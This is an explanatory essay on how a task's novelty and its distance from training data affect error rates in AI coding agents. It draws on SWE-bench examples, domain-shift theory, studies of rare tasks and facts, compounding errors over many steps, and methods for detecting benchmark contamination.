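# Task novelty and distance from training data as a source of error in AI agents

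## What makes a task new to an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line and deciding what to do next based on what they return. Somebody usually has to review the agent's work, and when it goes well, the reviewer often cannot tell why. The agent may be able to solve tasks of that kind in general, or its training data may have included this task, this code or this library. The reviewer needs to know how much more likely an error is when the task is unfamiliar to the agent.

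An agent consists of a model and a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and limits its turns or cost. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats any test of an agent as a test of both together. Training data is everything the model learned from, including the original text and code and the practice tasks developers train it on afterwards. The knowledge cut-off is the date after which little or nothing entered that data. Familiarity is how much of a task, its materials or its method was present in the training data, and novelty is the lack of familiarity.

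Much of the evidence comes from coding, where a computer can check the answer, and a large part of it comes from a single benchmark. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with tests. For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a copy of the repository from before the fix. A typical repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The agent must produce a patch, which hidden tests then check. At least one of these tests fails on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, while others check that nothing else broke. The reference fix is the change the project's developers made, which averages 33 lines. An agent's pass rate is the share of tasks it solves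 in a single attempt.

Most developers report scores on a smaller set, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how three engineers independently checked each of 1,699 tasks for unclear wording and unfair tests, which left 500. Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) reports that nearly half of those 500 come from one project, the web framework Django.

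### Five kinds of novelty

One of the Django tasks, `django__django-11999`, is a convenient example. A programmer who stores a customer's status as 1 or 2 can attach a readable label to each number, and Django then generates a method, `get_status_display()`, that returns the label. Some programmers prefer to write that method themselves, but Ouwerkerk reported in *Cannot override get_FOO_display() in Django 2.2+* that version 2.2 ignored the hand-written method and used the generated one. A small fix made Django generate the method only if the class does not already have one of that name.

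Very little about this task is new to a recent model. The report, the discussion and the fix have been public for years, and OpenAI found that models can reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes from memory. Jhunjhunwala's later report, *Model.get_FOO_display() does not work correctly with inherited choices*, describes a problem with the fix that arises when a class builds on another class and adds a third label. The new class inherits the old display method, so Django's check finds a method already there and does not generate a new one. The third value then appears as the bare code "C" instead of its label. If a model's training data ended between the two reports, it would have covered Django's classes, file layout and style of testing, but not this problem. Only the exact task would be new to that model. A task created or published after a model's cut-off is a fresh task for that model.

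Now suppose a company has written its own framework in Python, with the same bug in it. The mechanism and the repair are the same, but the repository is new to the agent as well, because the names and file layout are the company's own and the code was never public. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by disguising Django itself, so that the display method became a "render label" method in a folder with an unfamiliar name. With the real names, the agent searched Django's models folder for the method's usual pattern, found the faulty file almost at once and took 37 actions in total. With the disguised names it submitted the same patch but took 217 actions, most of them spent listing files, reading tests and reproducing the behaviour. Novelty added work in this case but caused no error. However, the scaffold stopped every run at 250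 actions, and with a limit of 200 the same run would probably have failed.

The components can be new too, by which I mean the library, the version, the programming language or the subject area.

In the Django discussion, Ouwerkerk's sample code ran under Django 2.1 and returned the hand-written text with Python 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8, but the generated label with Python 3.5, because older versions of Python did not keep track of the order in which a class lists its parts. Someone who knew only how Python 3.5 behaved would have predicted the wrong result for the later versions, and vice versa. If the company had written its framework in a rare language, the agent would have to work out from scratch how that language lets a programmer replace a generated method.

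Sometimes the agent knows the code and the components, but the environment behaves unexpectedly. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) uses the term environmental novelty for a change that leaves the goal the same but breaks an assumption behind a method that would otherwise succeed. In the paper's example, the usual solution writes a file to a working directory that has become read-only. For the display bug, an agent could edit the right lines while the tests load a different, installed copy of the framework. The edit would then have no effect, even though the agent's knowledge of Django was correct.

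Finally, a task can be new because nobody knows the solution. The display bug is a weak example. When Carlton Gibson, a Django maintainer, fixed the inheritance problem, he warned that the issue "will keep coming up" and leaned towards withdrawing the original fix. Nobody in the discussion could point to a rule that handles every combination of inheritance and hand-written methods without further special cases. Open problems in mathematics are clearer examples. No training data can contain the answer to such a problem, whatever the cut-off, although the techniques that lead to the answer may be familiar.

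A task can be new in several of these ways at once, and each calls for different checks. An agent in an unfamiliar repository may overlook a file, while one with outdated knowledge of a library may write code that would have worked two versions ago.

### Difficulty, missing context and size

Novelty tends to occur alongside other causes of error, and difficulty is the one people most easily confuse with it. The display bug was hard even for the people who knew Django best, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their trouble with it. They disagreed about whether the old behaviour had ever been correct, considered changing only the manual, and then merged a fix that caused the next bug.

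A task can also be new without being harder. *NovGrid* (2022), a test environment in which simple agents move around a grid, sorts changes to the world by their effect on the best solution. Some changes make the best route longer, such as a door that now needs two keys instead of one. Others shorten the route or leave its length unchanged. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. When the gravity or the length of the pole changed within reasonable limits, a program that still assumed the old values did just as well.

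Missing context is harder to separate from novelty, because work in a private repository usually involves both. As a rough test, information is missing, rather than merely new, if an excellent engineer on their first day would have to ask a colleague for it because they couldn't work it out from the code. For example, the team may have agreed in a chat three years ago that nobody overrides the in-house framework's display methods, and even a skilled engineer couldn't learn that rule from the code.

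Public projects have the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a task from the original benchmark whose test requires a warning with one exact wording, which the developers chose in a discussion that the agent cannot see. A model's familiarity with a project can hide such a gap. In another Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. On an equally vague task from a private repository, a model would have no such memory, and its failure would look like a lack of skill.

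Tests also miss conventions that matter to a project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the original human fixes. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches had functional faults, and others ignored the project's standards. METR thinks that better instructions could resolve many of these problems. If so, part of the shortfall came from missing context, even though the models had very probably seen these repositories in training.

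A task's size also affects how often an agent errs, separately from its novelty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates test questions on 18 scales, with separate scales for how unusual a question is, its volume, and the reasoning and knowledge it demands. The paper illustrates volume with an exercise of ten simple additions, all of which have to be right. The arithmetic is no harder than in a single addition, but a model that gets each sum right 98% of the time will get all ten right only about 82% of the time, if its errors are independent.

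### Why a gap in scores is not a measure of novelty

An agent can score lower on private tasks, meaning tasks built on code or documents that were never public, because more of them are long, even if novelty has no effect. Suppose an agent solves 90% of quick repairs and 40% of long ones, whether they are public or private. If nine in ten of the public tasks are quick but only half of the private ones are, it scores 85% on the public tasks and 65% on the private ones. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. Brand and Denain report that the people who vetted SWE-bench Verified judged 91% of its tasks to be under an hour's work for an engineer who knows the code. An easy set of private tasks could also hide a real loss from novelty.

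A single project's oddities can have the same effect. Jimenez and colleagues found that 32% of the tasks from the plotting library matplotlib had images in the issue text, compared with 2% of all tasks. A model that reads only text would do worse on the matplotlib tasks, however well it knew the library.

Scaffolds also affect scores, so two scores from different scaffolds are poor evidence about novelty, even if the tasks match perfectly. Brand and Denain cite results for the model GPT-4o of 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another on the same benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI publishes its own runs, reports that an upgrade of scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly, although the tasks had not become any more familiar.

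A fairer comparison keeps the task fixed and changes only how familiar it looks, as the disguised version of Django does. The disguise might make code harder to read for anyone, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to 110 tasks newer than the model they were testing. The pass rate on those tasks did not change, but it was only 17% to begin with, so the check is reassuring, though not very strong.

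### New to which model

Whether a task is new depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page from September 2026, lists four models with knowledge cut-offs of June 2026, May 2026, January 2026 and February 2025. A software library released in autumn 2025 could be in the training data of the first three but not of the last, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic gives a cut-off of June 2026 for all four newer models, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It defines the cut-off as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, but a library released only a month before that date will have left little material for the model to learn from.

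How new a task is also depends on what the agent can look up while it works. In the disguised repository, the code alone was enough, though the agent needed 180 extra actions. With web access, an agent can read the release notes of a library that wasn't in its training data, or even find the published fix for an old bug, so keeping a task out of the training data does little to guarantee that it is new to the agent. Singh and colleagues tested how far information can make up for unfamiliarity by telling agents what had changed in their environment, but not how to respond. The agents regained a substantial part of their lost performance, though not all of it.

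All this would be easier to settle if developers disclosed what their models were trained on, but they mostly do not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 for openness, reports an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the index added new criteria and companies. It lists training data among the subjects about which the companies are most opaque. Stanford HAI's summary of the index, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, extends that judgement to the entire industry.

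Even with full disclosure of the training data, we would still have to decide what counts as close to it. The in-house display bug is close to Django's in mechanism but not in the names involved. Boult and colleagues define something as new if it differs from what the agent has experienced by more than a chosen threshold, using a measure of difference that depends on the task. They count everything the agent has experienced, including what it doesn't remember. A model can similarly fail to recall a page that was in its training data.

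In practice, a reviewer has to infer how far a task is from the training data using observable signs, such as the task's date, whether the code was ever public, or how long the agent searched before its first edit. The 217 actions the agent took in the disguised repository were one such sign, and they ended in the same patch it had written when the names were familiar.

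## Why distance from the training data should raise the error rate

Novelty did not make the patch in the disguised repository worse, but there are good theoretical reasons to expect it to cause errors often. One is a theorem that predates today's language models.

### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a program that learns a yes-or-no rule from one kind of data and then applies it to another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users (the source) and then has to sort the email of a new user (the target). They prove that

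target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of the existing users' messages that the filter gets wrong. The divergence measures how much the two sets of email differ in ways that could matter to a filter of this type. Any two filters that the program could have learned may disagree about some share of the existing users' messages and a different share of the new user's. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of filters. For example, if one pair disagrees about 10% of the existing users' messages and 40% of the new user's, and no pair has a larger gap, half the divergence is 0.30. The term λ is the sum of the two error rates of the single filter that does best on both sets of email together. The full theorem has one more term, for the uncertainty in estimating the divergence from a limited sample.

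If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.30 and λ is 0.05, the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.40. To see why, suppose the best joint filter gets 2% of the old messages and 3% of the new ones wrong, so λ is 0.05. The trained filter gets 5% of the old messages wrong, so the two filters can disagree about at most 7% of them. On the new user's email, they can disagree about at most 30 percentage points more, or 37%. The joint filter gets 3% of the new messages wrong, so the trained filter gets at most 40% wrong.

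This is an upper limit, and the true error may still be 5%. The theorem shows only that a large distance allows for a large error. The divergence depends on the pair of filters with the widest gap, and the trained filter may not be in that pair. The new user may simply get a lot of email about gardening, and the filter may handle it as well as any other email.

The λ term covers changes in the correct output for a given input. Suppose a library function changed its behaviour between two versions, and nothing in the code shows which version a project uses. The inputs look the same, so the divergence is zero, but λ is large because no single rule is right for both versions. An agent with outdated knowledge of a library faces this problem until it checks the version number.

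Nobody can calculate the ceiling for a real agent. The theorem covers only yes-or-no rules, and a patch is not a yes-or-no answer. A large neural network can also learn so many rules that some pair of them will probably agree on nearly all familiar inputs and disagree on nearly all unfamiliar ones. Half the divergence is then close to 1, so the ceiling is about 100% and doesn't usefully limit the error rate.

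In experiments, the losses have been more regular than the theorem requires. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested image-recognition models on ordinary test data and on shifted data, including variants of standard photo collections, satellite images and wildlife pictures. Accuracy was generally lower on the shifted data, but it closely tracked ordinary accuracy, so the best models on one were usually the best on the other. This held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The link was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for one set of tissue scans. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the link can even reverse, with more accurate models on ordinary data doing worse on shifted data, when noisy training data is combined with irrelevant features.

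Neither paper tested whether the usual pattern also holds for agents. If it does, a stronger model should also do better on unfamiliar tasks, but its score on familiar tasks will still overstate how well it does on unfamiliar ones.

### Why predicting text favours common tasks

Language models have a more specific reason to do worse on rare tasks, which is that most of their training consists of predicting the next word of a text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that this training affects models even on tasks with exactly one right answer. (Autoregression is the technical name for next-word prediction.)

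The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The decoding method is the same for every shift, but some shifts are much more common in writing than others. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea.

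The argument rests on Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a decoding task, the probability of an answer is proportional to how well the coded text fits it multiplied by how common the answer is in general. For a perfect decoder, only one sentence fits the code, so it makes no difference how common that sentence is. A model's estimate of fit is imperfect, so it can output a wrong sentence that is more common than the right one. In one test, the correct answer was that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

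Suppose that "changed" is 50 times as common as "chanted" in such a sentence. If the model decodes so roughly that the code seems to fit "chanted" only 1.5 times as well as "changed", the right word, "chanted", gets a probability of about 3%. If the model has had enough practice for the code to fit "chanted" 1,000 times as well, the probability is about 95%. I made up these numbers, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models perform this calculation. But the example shows why a model is more likely to make mistakes when both the task and the answer are rare. It has had little practice at the task, so it can only roughly judge how well each answer fits, and it favors the more common one.

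The results matched the prediction. When GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 13, it got 51% right if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% on the other 22. An earlier version of the paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), gives accuracies of 82% for a shift of 1, 2% for a shift of 2 and 76% for a shift of 3. Difficulty can't explain the dip at 2. Frequency doesn't explain everything either, because GPT-4 did worse on a shift of 13 than on 1 or 3, even though 13 was by far the most common in the text the researchers searched.

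GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% for ascending and 80% for descending, so reversing the order doesn't explain the drop on words.

Rare inputs had a weaker effect on most tasks. McCoy and colleagues expected this, because neural networks usually handle a new example of a known task better than a new task. Throughout, they claim only that rare cases are harder for models, which doesn't support the idea of a "novelty horizon" that models cannot get past.

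The wrong answers also tended to look normal. GPT-4 was given a sentence about a university professor in a cipher with a shift of 10, and it returned the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Similarly, an agent working in a company's own framework would tend to write code that is correct in Django. A reviewer who also knows Django better than the in-house framework could easily miss the mistake.

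These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and in most of the tests they answered without working through the problem first. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. The model did about as well on the rare versions of the original tasks as on the common ones. But its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. When the team made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", accuracy was again lower for reverse alphabetical order than for alphabetical order.

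Some of the difficulty of rare tasks now showed up in the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. When o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first, it was right 99.9% of the time compared with 100%, but it used far more tokens. It also used far more tokens on the rare cipher than on the common one. On the other three pairs of tasks, token use was almost the same, so it is not a dependable sign that a task is rare.

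For newer models, the closest evidence comes from counting. The models in McCoy and colleagues' tests were often most accurate when the right answer was a multiple of ten, and such numbers are common in text. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models, including some from 2026, to count identical items. A typical model counted almost perfectly up to a limit and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Turning reasoning on did not change the median limit. Beyond the limit, many of the wrong answers were round numbers. We would expect this if models that lose count fall back on common answers, but Dai and Fan did not test how frequency affects the errors.

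### Rare facts

Facts allow a more direct test because researchers can count how often each one appears in public training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

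People who could read the relevant background text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the training text) and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that those documents caused the earlier success.

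They estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than a quintillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to match people on rare facts. Newer models have done much better than that estimate suggests. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. The difference in recall was larger. Without reasoning, the model could answer questions about 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning helped more with the rare facts and narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. But Wikipedia is probably in every large model's training data, so even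 the rare facts were not new to the models.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why larger models retain more rare material. In it, a network has room for a limited number of features and keeps the most useful ones. A feature's usefulness is how often its task comes up multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task's features reduce its error by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features score about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature scores 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, but one with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

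Huang and colleagues then mixed invented tasks into text at set frequencies and trained real language models of up to 4 billion parameters on it. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, rarity should cause fewer errors as models grow.

Newer results are mixed, though. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled more about well-known subjects than about obscure ones, but a smaller share of its statements about the well-known subjects was correct (62% compared with 69%). DeepSeek V3.2 did better on both measures when subjects were better known. Knowledge of a rare subject can also be partial. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on little-known facts with more than one verified answer. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one of the answers, but gave all of them only about half the time. A coding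 agent with similarly partial knowledge might remember one way to call a rare function but not the one the task needs.

### What changes when the model is an agent

Most of these tests asked a model to answer from memory. An agent can look things up, run code and correct its mistakes, which should weaken the link between familiarity and accuracy. With the cipher, an agent can write a few lines of Python that shift letters by any number of places. Its success then depends on how well it knows Python, a very familiar language, and hardly at all on how common the shift is.

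When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts, and the models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. An agent with good documentation for an unfamiliar library is in a similar position if it finds the right page.

But a model does not always follow what it has just read. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tests models on the same questions about two versions of a database, one with the real values and one with values altered to contradict familiar facts. Models could often follow the altered table when they only had to read a single cell. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy fell from 77% with the real values to 58% with the altered ones, even though the table contained everything it needed. An agent might similarly read that a function's arguments have changed order and then,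 several steps later, write them in the old order.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by rechecking it without outside information. A failing test provides such information. But if the agent bases its own test on the same misunderstanding of the library as its code, the test will pass and the mistake will remain.

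The number of steps has the opposite effect, because small losses add up, as in the exercise of ten additions. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If each step goes right 99% of the time, the agent succeeds in 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of its attempts. If novelty lowers the figure to 97% per step, it succeeds in only 40%. A drop of two percentage points per step, which would be hard to notice by watching a few steps, lowers the success rate for the whole task by 34 points.

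If the agent makes an error on 3% of steps but finds and repairs half of those errors, each step goes right 98.5% of the time and the success rate rises to about 64%. It would have to repair two thirds of the errors to get back to 74%.

This arithmetic assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before. Real errors often share a cause. Suppose an agent misunderstands the library in one task out of ten and gets 30% of the steps wrong in that task, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. The average error rate is still 3% per step, but the agent now succeeds in 90% of tasks instead of 40%. The average also greatly understates the error rate on tasks where the agent misunderstands the library.

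Errors can also make later errors more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. A manual review found something similar in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 48% on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. According to the paper, judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. If one mistake already ruins the task, later mistakes don't change the outcome, so self-conditioning matters mainly because it makes recovery less likely.

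Actions also differ in how much harm they can do. If every action had carried a 1% risk of ruining the task, disguising Django would have reduced the agent's chance of success from 69% (over 37 actions) to 11% (over 217). One successful run isn't enough to rule that out, but most of the extra actions only gathered information, which rarely does harm and often prevents it. Assuming the same risk for every action would therefore probably exaggerate the total risk in a run like this.

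### A fall in accuracy, a rise in effort, or both

The predicted effect of novelty therefore depends on whether the agent can discover its mistakes. If tests or error messages expose them and the agent has time to respond, novelty should mainly increase effort, with the agent taking more actions, using more tokens and making more failed attempts before it reaches the same result. If nothing exposes them, accuracy should fall while effort stays about the same, because the agent has no reason to keep looking. When turns or cost are limited, the extra effort can also make the agent reach the limit before it finishes, so a test would show both more effort and lower accuracy.

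The loss in performance should also be greater on long tasks than on short ones, at least where the extra steps can do harm. It should be greater for rare libraries and languages than for popular ones, especially when the agent has no documentation to read. Larger models should have a smaller loss. A test that records only the pass rate would not measure any rise in the agent's effort.

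## Evidence that models remember public benchmark tasks

To test whether familiarity makes agents more reliable, researchers first need tasks they know are familiar to a model. SWE-bench Verified is the obvious candidate because its issues and fixes have been on GitHub for years, though a model hasn't necessarily learned from a task just because it is public. Researchers therefore look for contamination, meaning the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in the training data of a model tested on it. If the developer has published the training data, researchers can search it. Otherwise they have to infer its contents from the model's behavior.

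### Searching the training data

An overlap search cuts a benchmark task into short pieces and looks for each piece in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at every word, and calculates

overlap = pieces that occur in the training data ÷ all pieces

A task with an overlap below 20% counts as clean, one between 20% and 80% as suspicious, and one at 80% or above as dirty. For question-and-answer benchmarks the search covers only the questions, so a task can count as dirty even if the training data never contained its answer.

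Matches in code can also be false alarms, because many projects share the same licence notices and standard functions, so somebody has to check them. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 programming benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model. Software flagged 6,643 pairs of similar texts, and two people independently judged each pair. They confirmed that 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had duplicates in the training data, compared with an average of 4.8% for Python benchmarks.

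Overlap searches mostly miss text that has the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such rewordings in the training data of Olmo 3, another open model. One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that does the same job with different names and a different method. Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1% of the model's original training text, along with all of its later training data, but still found at least one rewording for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of a set of problems from the contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these rewordings.

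A bug in a large repository is much more specific than a ten-line exercise, so those percentages probably don't apply to SWE-bench. But the bug or its fix can also appear in a forum post, release notes and every later version of the repaired file, and an overlap search that starts from the issue text could miss all of them.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

Training a language model on a text raises the probability it assigns to the text's tokens. Likelihood tests therefore treat an unusually predictable text as one the model was probably trained on. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several of these tests, including Min-K%, which examines the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

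Tests of whether a model saw a text in training perform poorly when researchers can check the answers. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 of them on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using seen and unseen texts matched in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. The best tests reached an average score of 0.68, meaning they would rank a random seen text above a random unseen one 68% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so the tests are far too weak to settle whether a model has seen a particular task.

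When Shi and colleagues dropped the matching, some scores changed by as much as 0.42, because the tests partly detected differences between the texts that were unrelated to training. Several earlier studies had compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, and a test can score well on that comparison just by distinguishing old text from new. Comparisons of SWE-bench tasks with new ones have the same problem.

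Most likelihood tests also need the model's token probabilities. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, rule them out for commercial models because outsiders cannot see the models' internal values. Later training with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers, can also hide the evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that it weakened the statistical traces of earlier exposure while most of the gain in scores remained.

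### Asking models what they remember

Researchers can still test a commercial model for contamination by asking it for benchmark details that the prompt does not contain. This test can miss contamination if the model has learned a text but cannot recite it, or if its developer has trained it not to reproduce text word for word. It can also raise false alarms, because a strong model may work out a detail that it never saw. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats both safeguards against reciting text and the difficulty of telling memory from reasoning as open questions for recent models.

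OpenAI used this method in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference fix and tests. It could change its approach after each reply and write the first words of the other model's answer. A judge model graded how much new information about the task each reply contained. Where the recall looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

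All three models in OpenAI's audit reproduced some reference fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model recalled, so the audit does not show how common such recall is.

One published example is `django__django-11451`, an issue in which Django's login code queries the database even when there is no username. GPT-5.2 received the task's ID and the fragment "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file, class and method, and wrote the condition that the reference fix adds, `if username is None or password is None`, followed by an early return. Someone who knows Django well could have guessed the method and the username check. The password check is better evidence of memory, because the fragment doesn't mention a password.

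OpenAI describes this as the exact reference fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. Some websites identify users by another value, such as an email address, which Django's method first copies into the empty `username` variable. The reference fix checks for missing values after this step, but GPT-5.2's version checks before it and would reject those logins. GPT-5.2 labeled its answer approximate. An agent that remembers a fix this well would still need to read the code and run the tests.

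Of the other two examples, the first is stronger evidence. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a task about usernames that end in a line break, and it gave the issue's content and the corrected pattern in both places where the fix changes it. It could hardly have worked these out by reasoning, since the prompt didn't describe the bug. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The fix deleted those lines, so Opus may have remembered the old file and not the fix.

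Chen and colleagues open their paper with an experiment that gives an idea of how common recall is. Human experts split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces of information, ordered from broad to specific, and revealed them to a model one round at a time. The model could not see the repository, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether the model had produced anything specific to the task that was not yet in the prompt. They graded the result as no recall, recall of files or symbols (such as function names), recall of the logic of the repair, or recall of the patch or tests.

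Every model Chen and colleagues tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%, or about 90 tasks. The 18% figure is safer, because the 65% may include tasks where a model only named a file, which it could do from a general knowledge of Django. Chen and colleagues don't report running the same procedure on fresh tasks, which would have shown how often a model infers such details correctly.

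### Naming the faulty file

Liang and colleagues included comparison tasks. They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models could not see the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

That could have explanations other than memory. Some issues mention the file, and a model that knows Django's layout can often tell where a bug in the display method must be. The comparisons help distinguish memory from these other explanations. The averages below are calculated from the accuracies that Liang and colleagues chart for each model.

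| Tasks | o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 64% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from other popular projects | 55% | 50% |

The other popular projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which models should know roughly as well as Django. Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember individual tasks and are also biased towards the benchmark's 12 projects. The averages support the first conclusion better than the second, because on newer issues the models did no better in the benchmark's projects than in the others. Their advantage seems limited to the older tasks.

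When Liang and colleagues left out issues that contained file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the other projects, so mentions of the file don't explain the gap. Clearer writing might explain part of it, because people selected the Verified tasks for clear descriptions. But many of the newer issues may predate the models' knowledge cut-offs, in which case the comparison understates the effect of exposure.

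*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports a similar test of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, comparing SWE-Bench-Verified with tasks from September 2025, which are newer than both models. Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 73% of the Verified tasks and 34% of the September tasks. When it was also given a list of the repository's files, it did so for 84% and 74%. With the list, it did slightly better on a set of tasks from January 2025 than on Verified.

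Most of the advantage in finding one correct file disappeared when the model no longer had to know the file names. An agent can list the files with a single command, so remembering their names saves it some searching but may not change the result. The gap stayed large when the model had to name every file in the fix (76% compared with 28%). However, the paper doesn't adjust for how many files each fix touches, and a fix in one file is easier to match completely. Also, only 50 tasks were from September.

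Liang and colleagues tried two more direct tests of memory. In one, they showed the models the code that comes just before a changed passage and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% to 32% of the Verified tasks, and Claude Opus 4 did so most often. Some of these matches may be good guesses, because a passage can be very short and the researchers did not run the test on fresh tasks for comparison.

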